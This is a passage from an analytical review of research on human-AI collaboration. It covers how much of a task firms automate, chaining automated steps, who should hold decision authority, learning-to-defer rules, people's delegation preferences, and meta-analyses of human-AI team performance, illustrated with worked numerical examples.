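The 2025 model compares a person with a finished machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the firm choose how accurate to make its AI system. It models a task as a series of small classification decisions, such as whether an X-ray is normal. People do whatever the system leaves unresolved. The firm automates the task fully if it pays for enough accuracy to match the error rate of the people who do the task now, and partially if it pays for less.

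Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to work out how much labour a given accuracy saves. Entropy can be thought of as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach an answer. A zoologist identifying an animal as one of 512 equally likely species needs nine questions, because each one can halve the list. A system that narrows the list to four species leaves two questions, so it saves seven-ninths of the zoologist's time.

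This relies on psychological research in which people took longer to respond when there was more uncertainty. Much of that research timed quick reactions and reading, so it is weak evidence about how long people take to tell apart two nearly identical bats. The last two questions may take the most time.

Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. Li and colleagues gave an image-recognition model extra training under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a formula to the results. It implies these savings in labour:

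| Task | Small system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Choosing among 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The larger system uses four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation, because its model is 20 times the size and trains for five times as many steps. On the simple task, it performs 11 percentage points better.

Whether it is worth paying to automate the last part of a task depends on how much work the system will do. Suppose checking product photos costs a shop $20,000 a year in wages. A system that does 80% of the checking costs $50,000 a year, and one that does all of it costs $500,000. Adding users to either system costs nothing.

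| Shops sharing the system | Net saving from the 80% system | Net saving from the full system | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$34,000 | −$480,000 | Keep people |
| 5 | $30,000 | −$400,000 | Partial automation |
| 1,000 | $15.95 million | $19.5 million | Full automation |

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks in the US economy that depend at least partly on vision. They surveyed 3,778 people in late 2023 about typical error rates, and used GPT-4o to estimate how complicated each task was, with researchers checking its answers. The results, as shares of the pay that goes to the visual part of these tasks, follow the same pattern:

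| Who shares one system | Worth automating partially | Worth automating fully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

The paper concludes that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. Its figures support this for firms that build their own systems, but once firms can share systems, nearly all the work goes to full automation. Sharing within a single industry group is enough to bring the total to 96.7%. Even the partial systems at that level do 93.4% of the visual work on average, so partial automation can leave people with very little to do.

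The economy-wide figure is an upper bound because it assumes that a task is the same everywhere, when one shop may accept a photo that another would reject. It also covers only computer vision, and the tasks worth automating account for less than 4% of all US pay. Still, companies already rent general language models from a few suppliers and pay per use, so for that kind of work the shared case seems closer to reality than the single-firm one. A firm would then pay mostly for accuracy on whatever is specific to its business.

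How much to automate depends on a task's complexity as well as on scale. In the model, with sharing at the industry level, machines take over 24% of airport security screeners' work time, almost all of it through full automation, because most of their visual tasks involve only a few categories. For zoologists and wildlife biologists, whose tasks involve more than 250 categories, the figure is 6%, all of it through partial automation. People keep the work that is hardest to classify, which isn't the same as work that requires judgement. Deciding how many errors are acceptable would take judgement, but the model bases that limit on people's current error rates.

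### Why machines take over neighbouring steps together

Li and colleagues assess each task separately, but in most work one step feeds the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as such a sequence. A person can do a step by hand. In an assisted step, AI does the work and a person reviews the output. In an automated step, the output goes straight into another machine step without review. A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an assisted one.

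If the machine fails, the person has to ask it to try again, so a step with a 50% chance of success takes two attempts on average. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, and the person reviews only the last one. Its expected time is therefore

time to instruct the machine and review the last step / (the steps' chances of success multiplied together).

Suppose the shop's developer has a fault to repair in three steps, with times in minutes:

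| Step | By hand | One attempt with the agent | Agent's chance of success | Expected time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 30 | 10 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Write the fix | 10 | 10 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Write the tests and pull request | 40 | 10 | 90% | 11.1 |

If the agent does all three steps in one chain, the expected time is 10 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 15.4 minutes. Assigning each step to whichever side performs it better, as the Fitts list implies, would take 32.2 minutes. The developer would write the fix by hand, being quicker at that step, and use the agent for the first and last steps. This takes longer because the developer has to review the agent's diagnosis before writing the fix and give the agent new instructions afterwards.

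The chain is less attractive if one step is very hard for the agent. If the agent had only a 20% chance of getting the fix right, the chain would take 62 minutes, and the developer should write the fix by hand. In this example, writing it by hand is faster when the agent's chance of success is below about 38%. The position of the hard step also matters. If it came last instead of in the middle, the developer could chain the two easy steps, do the hard one by hand, and finish in 22 minutes instead of 32. Demirer and colleagues give teaching as an example. Preparing a lecture groups research, slides and examples together, which suits a chain, while tutoring mixes the same activities with constant responses to a student.

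So far the developer's job has stayed the same, which Demirer and colleagues call the short run. If the three steps instead belong to an analyst, a developer and a tester, and each of the two hand-offs takes 15 minutes, a fault takes 110 minutes by hand. It takes 62 minutes if all three people use the agent wherever it saves time within their own jobs. A chain can't cross from one job into another, so the firm can get down to 15 minutes only by merging the jobs, which it can do in the long run.

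Merging jobs has a cost in the model because the firm pays a worker for all the skills the job requires, in every hour worked. In one of the paper's examples, reading its units as hours, the first step takes four hours at skill level 2, the second takes two hours at skill level 4, and handing over takes five hours. Two specialists cost 26 and one generalist costs 36. If AI reduces the requirement for each step to two hours at skill level 2, the generalist costs 16 and the specialists 18, so the firm merges the jobs. A firm may also choose AI that is slower than a person. An expert at skill level 5 who needs five hours costs 25, while a worker at skill level 1 who needs eight one-hour attempts with AI costs 8.

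These results assume that a person can recognise a failed chain by reviewing only its last step, and that the review takes the same time however long the chain is. That seems optimistic. A developer who reads a pull request may not realise that the agent misdiagnosed the cause, and a longer chain gives the reviewer more to miss. In the three-step example, the chain beats working step by step only if each attempt takes less than about 21 minutes to instruct and review.

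The model also bears on the supposed paradox of better tools. In another of the paper's examples, a job has a hard step that needs a lot of skill and an easy step that takes a long time, and AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.25 and 0.77, it uses AI only to assist with the easy step, and the cost falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it puts both steps into one chain, and the cost drops to about 4 at a quality of 0.9. Better AI therefore leads first to more assisted work and then, suddenly, to an automated step, which is nearly the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues predict. A firm that has seen only the gradual stage could easily conclude that its employees' jobs are safe.

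Demirer and colleagues find some evidence for chains in data on how people use Claude at work. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and occupations whose AI-suitable steps are scattered hand over fewer of them. Similar steps in different occupations are also more likely to go to AI where it performs the steps around them, so the pattern probably isn't just due to neighbouring steps resembling each other. The main weakness is that a GPT model put each occupation's steps in order, rather than someone who had watched the work.

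### The last ten per cent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the remaining work could expand to fill the day and make people far more productive. In July, Gans asked in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when this would happen and when the job would just get smaller.

Suppose ten lawyers each spend 40 hours on a case, with 36 hours going to document review and four to strategy. If AI takes over the review and nothing else changes, one lawyer can handle all ten cases. The lawyers might instead spend some of the saved time on strategy. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it matters most where one weak part spoils the whole result. If each case now gets 12 hours of strategy, the firm needs three lawyers. Keeping all ten busy would take more than three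 times as many cases. Lower prices and better service might bring those in, but that depends on how many people want a lawyer and go without.

Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. Gans uses work by Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why. If software removes the routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's job, the clerk is left with problem-solving and dealing with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software instead does the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, and wages may fall while employment rises.

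Firms may also change which duties a job includes. A hospital whose AI reads scans could have radiologists both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could split those duties between two specialists. Some changes never appear in wage records. For example, a software engineer who saves time on routine debugging might spend it perfecting a tool they enjoy working on, while working the same hours for the same pay.

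Gans recommends asking which tasks AI can do, what expertise remains, whether freed attention improves quality, whether firms will redraw the job, how much demand will grow, and what the data leave out. These questions are more useful than a single forecast, though he doesn't estimate how common each outcome will be. Amodei's version also assumes that the last 10% stays with people. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since the last part of a task is the most expensive to automate, but Demirer and colleagues find that a chain of machine steps absorbs a short human step between them. The last 10% could also be manual work, such as carrying boxes that the robot can't grip, rather than judgement.

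### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic estimates its model leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) dates the figure to August and adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic's post on the pace of AI development puts the share that Claude led in February at under 1%. The company's models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

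If leading research means roughly what it would mean for a person, Claude was making some of the choices about what to try next, which the 2025 model reserves for people. That is evidence against the view that machines can only apply judgement people have given them in advance. An agent that reads a failed result and changes its plan is exercising judgement during the task, even if a researcher might do it better.

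But the 26% isn't an estimate of ρ. A company might let Claude lead a project because its judgement is as good as a researcher's, or because its judgement is somewhat worse but it is so cheap that the company can run many projects at once. People may also have given Claude the projects it was most likely to manage. Nor can we tell from the figure who chose the questions or decided that an answer was good enough to use, since whoever leads a project may have no say in whether it is worth doing.

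Another of the company's experiments comes closer to testing judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher. The 64% figure is hard to interpret, because agreeing with a researcher that often would mean something very different from beating one that often. The rise is easier to interpret, and suggests that ρ is increasing.

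In ordinary coding, people still seem to make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026, and found that this was true of a typical session, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which fits the idea that human judgement and machine execution are complements. But most of these sessions took place before the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research.

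Even at Anthropic, the parts of research that AI hasn't sped up take a lot of time. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. On average, a piece of research therefore still takes more than half as long as it would without AI. Some of that time presumably goes to people making decisions, and some to waiting for experiments to finish. Better judgement would shorten the waiting only by leading people to run fewer experiments.

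## Who should decide each case

When a person and a machine both work on a case, the organisation has to settle which of them holds the decision right, meaning the final say. For example, the shop could let its coding agent merge small repairs but leave changes to the payment system to the developer. Giving each decision to whoever gets it right more often can be a bad policy, because people may work less hard on decisions that aren't theirs.

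### Authority and effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives the final say to either a person or an AI system. At first, neither knows which options are good, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than guessing. The person can work to find out, and succeeds more often by working harder. The AI finds out with a fixed probability, without extra effort. The one without the final say then reports what it knows, and the other chooses.

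The person and the organisation also want slightly different things. For instance, a lorry driver might prefer a route that passes through a friend's town at lunchtime. If the AI has found the answer, it picks the option the organisation would prefer.

Suppose the online shop features one product a week on its home page. The most profitable choice would bring in an extra $100. The shop's buyer has a personal favourite that would bring in $90, and would be half as satisfied to see the most profitable product featured. An AI system identifies the most profitable product in 70% of weeks. If neither finds a product to feature, the page stays as it is and the shop gains nothing.

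Let e be the buyer's chance of working out the answer, and let the effort cost the buyer e²/2, on a scale where seeing their favourite on the page is worth 1. The buyer then does best by setting e equal to whatever an answer is worth to them. If the buyer has the final say, an answer replaces the AI's suggestion, which would have given them 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average, so it is worth 0.65. If the AI has the final say, the buyer's answer matters only in the 30% of weeks when the AI has none, so it is worth 0.3. The shop's average gain is

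buyer decides: e × $90 + (1 − e) × 0.7 × $100

AI decides: 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × e × $90.

| | Buyer decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's chance of finding an answer | 65% | 30% |
| Weeks with the buyer's favourite on the page | 65% | 9% |
| Weeks with the AI's choice on the page | 24.5% | 70% |
| Weeks with no answer from either | 10.5% | 21% |
| Average weekly gain | $83.00 | $78.10 |

The AI finds an answer more often than the buyer, and its answers are worth more, but the shop loses $4.90 a week by giving it the final say. The loss comes entirely from the buyer's reduced effort, because the shop would make $87.55 with the AI in charge if the buyer kept working as hard. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

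A more accurate AI can also make the shop worse off:

| How often the AI finds the answer | Gain if the buyer decides | Gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| 50% | $80.00 | $72.50 |
| 70% | $83.00 | $78.10 |
| 90% | $90.00 | $90.90 |
| Always | $95.00 | $100.00 |

If there were no AI, the buyer in this example would work out the answer every week, which makes them unusually sensitive to its presence. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always benefits the organisation if people's effort responds weakly enough to it, or if their interests are far enough from the organisation's. In other cases, the organisation may prefer an AI that is worse than the best available. It may even want what they call an antagonistic AI, which suggests options the person dislikes so that the person works harder to avoid them. In the example, an AI whose suggestions gave the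 buyer no satisfaction would bring the shop's gain back up to $90, the same as having no AI.

The model leaves out pay, and a share of the profits might keep the buyer attentive and cost less than a machine designed to be irritating. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. In the model, the case for leaving the decision with the buyer disappears once the AI finds the answer in about 88% of weeks, so it supports human authority only over mediocre machines. How far it applies depends on how strongly real people's effort responds, which the paper doesn't estimate.

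### Formal and real authority

Athey and colleagues adapted their model from one about a boss and a subordinate, published by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in 1997. In the original, the boss could also work to learn about the options. In the adapted model, the AI does this for the boss. The central distinction in the older model, as Espinal Maya (2026) summarises it in *From Automation to Augmentation*, is between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the options will usually accept the subordinate's proposal, and so has only formal authority.

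Machines can acquire real authority in the same way, so requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person is in control. When the buyer has the final say, the AI's choice still goes on the home page in about a quarter of weeks. If the AI improved until it always found the answer, its choice would go on the page in half of weeks, even though the rule about who decides hadn't changed. A developer who merges every pull request without reading it keeps formal authority over the shop's code but gives up nearly all the real authority.

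There is little research on how firms should divide decisions between people and machines. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on technology and the design of work, and found that only 14 had direct evidence about how decision authority is allocated.

### Who directs the tool in a team of two

Two people who share a machine also have to agree on who controls it. In the last part of their 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues consider a team with an opportunity specialist, who is better at noticing what could be improved, and a payoff specialist, who is better at getting value from a finished result. One of them controls execution, which means directing the tool and deciding how much effort to put in. Each message between them carries a penalty, κ (kappa), for the time they spend explaining and coordinating.

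If the payoff specialist is in control, the opportunity specialist has to report every opportunity. If the opportunity specialist is in control, they need to consult the payoff specialist only about attempts that succeed. With p as the controlling specialist's chance of success, the net value of an opportunity is

payoff specialist in control: p × value of a success − cost of the attempt − κ

opportunity specialist in control: p × (value of a success − κ) − cost of the attempt.

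In the shop, the opportunity specialist might be a support manager who hears all the complaints, and the payoff specialist might be the developer. Suppose a success is worth $100 and a message costs $10. An attempt costs $5 if the developer directs the coding agent and $5.50 if the manager does.

| Coding agent | Developer's chance of success | Manager's chance of success | Value with developer in control | Value with manager in control |
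|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 50% | $55.00 | $39.50 |
| Good | 90% | 90% | $75.00 | $75.50 |
| Nearly perfect | 99% | 99% | $84.00 | $83.60 |

With a weak agent, the developer should be in control because they are much better at execution. A good agent removes most of that advantage, so the manager, whose strength is judging what needs doing, should be in control instead. The manager doesn't have to send a message about the 10% of attempts that fail, which saves $1 per opportunity and outweighs the developer's 50-cent cost advantage. When the agent almost never fails, this saving shrinks to 10 cents and the developer should be in control again, although the choice then makes a difference of less than 1%.

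Agrawal and colleagues argue for these shifts in words, but in their worked example, improving the tool makes no difference to who should be in control. They also count it as a drawback that an opportunity specialist in control puts in less effort, because each success brings the cost of a message. This worry seems misplaced, because an opportunity specialist who put in as much effort as the payoff specialist would still avoid the messages about failures, and would choose less effort only if that left the team better off. So if both execute equally well at the same cost, the opportunity specialist is never the worse choice.

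But the manager sends fewer messages only if they can recognise failures without help. If they can't tell a broken repair from a working one, they have to ask the developer about every attempt and lose their advantage.

The paper gives publishing as a real example. Desktop publishing moved control from typesetters to editors, and later software let individual writers publish their own work. This fits the idea that better tools move control away from people skilled at execution, but control then passed to writers and never returned to typesetters.

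### Letting the machine pass cases on

An organisation can give different cases to different decision-makers. The buyer in the earlier example had to choose how hard to work before knowing whether the AI had an answer. Suppose instead that the AI went first and passed on only the weeks it couldn't resolve. The buyer would know that their effort counted and would work out the answer in each of those weeks. The shop would gain 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $90 = $97, more than under either arrangement above. This requires an AI that can identify the weeks it can't resolve.

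Computer scientists say that a system defers when it passes a case to a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which either accepts that answer or sends the case to a person. The training data include the facts of each past case, the correct answer, and the answer a person gave. For each new case, the system learns to compare the probability that its own best answer is right with the probability that the person's answer would be. The person may do better on some cases because they have information that the system lacks, perhaps for privacy reasons.

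Training aims to minimise the average of

the cost of the machine's errors on the cases it keeps + the cost of the person's errors on the cases it passes on.

If all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free, the best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right. Mozannar and Sontag implement this rule by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer in each case, and also raises the score of deferring if the person got that case right. On a new case, the system picks the option with the highest score.

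They train both parts together because a system with limited capacity should specialise in what the person does badly. Suppose the shop wants a simple system to handle refund requests, and its staff are excellent at spotting fraud but careless with routine claims. A system trained without regard to the staff might split its capacity between the two jobs and do both poorly. One trained to work with the staff can concentrate on routine claims and leave suspected fraud to them.

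The calculation can also include a charge for the person's time. Let L be the cost of an error, k the cost of having a person handle a case, p the machine's chance of being right and q the person's. The machine should keep the case if

L(1 − p) ≤ L(1 − q) + k, which simplifies to p ≥ q − k/L.

If a wrong refund decision costs $100, staff time costs $5 per request and staff are right 90% of the time, a request sent to staff costs $15 on average: $10 in errors and $5 in time. The machine should decide any request it has at least an 85% chance of getting right.

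| Machine's chance of being right | Expected cost if the machine decides | Expected cost if staff decide | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $3 | $15 | Machine |
| 88% | $12 | $15 | Machine |
| 60% | $40 | $15 | Staff |

At 88%, staff would be slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the cost of their time. If an error cost $1,000, the threshold would rise to 89.5% and staff would decide that request. The $100 figure is a judgement about payoffs, and a single figure may be too crude. A shop that would much rather pay a dishonest customer than refuse an honest one needs a separate cost for each mistake.

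The rule also depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. If the machine's confidence is 88% on requests where it is right only 70% of the time, each one costs the shop $30 on average instead of $12.

### How deferral changes the person

The threshold above assumes that staff are right 90% of the time, whatever the request or time of day, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the shop's staff drop from 90% accuracy to 80% during the day, the threshold should fall from 85% to 75%. A request the machine is 80% sure about should then go to staff early in the day and stay with the machine later.

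Mou and colleagues compared a fixed deferral rule with rules that track the person's accuracy over time. In one test, the machine could pass images to simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Depending on the annotator, a rule that tracked accuracy raised the team's score by between less than one percentage point and 3.4 points (from 90.4% to 93.8%). The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

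Such a rule gets data on a person's accuracy only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired person, it can't detect when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

Deferral may itself cause the fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people who improve as they warm up, then get worse as the machine sends them more cases. For such people, the $5 charge is too low, because each request also tires them slightly before the next. People also take breaks and go home. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method for experts whose availability and accuracy change.

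Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral rules tend to send people the kinds of case that were rare in the machine's training data. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. Rules meant to defer about 10% of all scans deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

To test how this affects people, they asked 226 participants to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some saw an even mix, while others saw mostly one kind. Those with the lopsided mix were less accurate on the kind they saw most, whichever it was. The researchers tentatively compare them to students in a multiple-choice exam who start to doubt themselves after answering "B" several times in a row. Staff who receive mostly fraudulent refund requests might similarly approve a few of them because they doubt that so many could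 be fraudulent. But the galaxy task needed no expertise, and professionals who know what mix to expect might react differently.

Just telling people that a machine has deferred to them can change what they do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. When the AI withheld a prediction, the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you". They then left more conditions that needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI.

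Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral told them nothing about whether the patient had the condition. They all did the cases without AI first, so the order could explain part of the difference. An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate, but its researchers doubted that the result would carry over to other tasks.

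The shop therefore has to base its threshold on how accurate its staff are on the requests the machine sends them, measured under normal working conditions, rather than on their past record across all refund requests. If that accuracy is 80%, the threshold should be 75%. But moving the threshold changes which requests staff receive, so the shop would have to measure again.

### What people want to delegate

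Deferral rules suit cases with one answer that somebody can later mark right or wrong. An agent that books a holiday makes dozens of choices, and few people have a record of past holidays to train it on, so its user has to decide how much to hand over and which steps need approval.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings of 45 scenarios. The main measure was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

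Travel had the highest average rating, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Work tasks averaged 1.96, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Overall, people wanted the AI to do everything in 15% of ratings and nothing in 16%. For personal finance, they wanted it to do everything in 17% of ratings, the third-largest share of any category, and nothing in 19%, the second-largest.

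Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more desire to delegate, after adjusting for other factors. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

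Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted help scheduling appointments but wanted to approve each one before the AI confirmed it. In written answers about how the AI should do the task, 48% asked it to work by itself and 66% asked it to assist or collaborate, with some asking for both. Only 9% explicitly asked to keep approval, oversight or the final decision. Others may have taken that for granted, since the question didn't ask about it directly, but the figure only weakly supports the idea that most people want checkpoints.

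Workers seem to want more involvement than the technology requires. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 844 tasks in 104 occupations by Yijia Shao and others. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

Neither finding shows who would do the work better. Wheeler's participants rated imaginary agents and never saw one succeed or fail. People might want to keep a task that a machine does more accurately, or hand over one it does badly. A team's measured results can also differ from what its members expect.

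Preferences still belong in the decision, but separately from performance. In the refund formula, p and q measure accuracy, while a preference for doing the task oneself changes k. Suppose a family planning a holiday faces the same figures, except that they enjoy planning so much that they would pay $5 to do it. Their k is −$5, so the machine should take over only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right. A worry about losing a fulfilling activity also changes k, and no test of the machine could show that the worry is mistaken. Trust is different because it is largely a belief about p, which can turn out to be wrong.

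## Whether people and machines do better together

On average across experiments, a person and a machine working together have done worse than the better of the two working alone. Organisations often keep a person involved in a machine's decisions because they expect the pair to do better than either would alone.

### Rescues and wrong overrules

Suppose a person and a machine separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 90 right and the person gets 80, including 6 of the 10 that the machine gets wrong.

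| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 74 | 16 |
| Machine wrong | 6 | 4 |

If somebody could always tell which of the two to believe, the team would get 96 right, a gain of 6. But they disagree on 22 questions, and the machine is right on 16 of those. Now suppose the person sees the machine's answers and has the final say. They rescue 3 of the machine's errors and wrongly overrule 7 of its correct answers, so the team gets

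90 + 3 − 7 = 86.

That is 6 more than the person would get alone, so the team would look like a success in a study that only compared people with and without the machine. But the team gain is −4, so the organisation would do better to let the machine decide everything.

Here the team gets 3 answers wrong through over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 7 through under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Telling the person to trust the machine more would probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The main problem is that the person can't tell which disagreements they are right about. They were right in 3 of the 10 cases where they overruled the machine, barely better than the 27% expected from choosing disagreements at random. Overruling would have helped the team only if they had been right in more than half of those cases.

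*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof by Peng and others that a team generally can't gain from combining answers if its rule for doing so uses only each partner's overall accuracy. In the example, such a rule would always pick the machine and get 90. To do better, the team needs some information about the particular case, such as the machine's confidence or a symptom that only the person can see.

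### What the average experiment shows

The usual starting point for the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers put these on a common scale by dividing each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores.

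On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, and worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and two features helped explain the variation:

| Comparisons | Average team gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
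| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as filling in boilerplate, that a machine does at least as well as a person. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

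In one set of experiments included in the analysis, whether working together helped depended on which partner was stronger. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it. A simpler explanation for the losses is that people favour their own answers, which lowers accuracy only when the AI is better, but that wouldn't explain the gain on birds.

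In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and could again be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although researchers had put a lot of work into both.

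### Results with newer models

Most of those experiments used systems that sort things into categories, and hardly any used a chatbot. The same team's successor, published in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and found no wrong numbers among the results it checked.

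The new analysis has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the old one. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with the most unusual experiments left out. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so teams haven't clearly got worse, but there is no sign they have got better.

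Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of them whether the person was helping. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so many of the models tested are presumably well behind those people use now.

Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both measures. Explanations, which had made no difference in 2024, were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. The researchers call these findings exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

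People working with AI can do much worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and others in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors with OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a forecasting tournament about new ventures, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone. The organisers combined the predictions afterwards, so they didn't test what would happen if people and models discussed the ventures.

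*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), however, reports a gain. In its experiment, people who managed stock with both a language model and a conventional planning algorithm scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with only the algorithm. The result is very unlikely to be chance, but it is an average over only three stock-control problems. Results vary so much that an average loss is a poor guide to how a particular team will do, though it is a reason to test that team.

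### How radiologists used an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of why human-AI teams underperform. (Nikhil Agarwal is not Ajay Agrawal, the economist who co-wrote the models of judgement.) The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read old chest X-rays, paying companies that supply radiologists to US hospitals and working with a hospital group in Vietnam.

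The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It uses only the X-ray to estimate the probability that each of several conditions is present. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw CheXpert's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

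Radiologists vary a lot in skill and are expensive to hire, so the researchers wanted to compare each one with themselves. They did this in three ways:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Fifteen patients in each of the four conditions, with no patient repeated |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI and then with it |

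The second and third groups show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed with AI. The first group avoids the risk that the radiologist remembered the patient.

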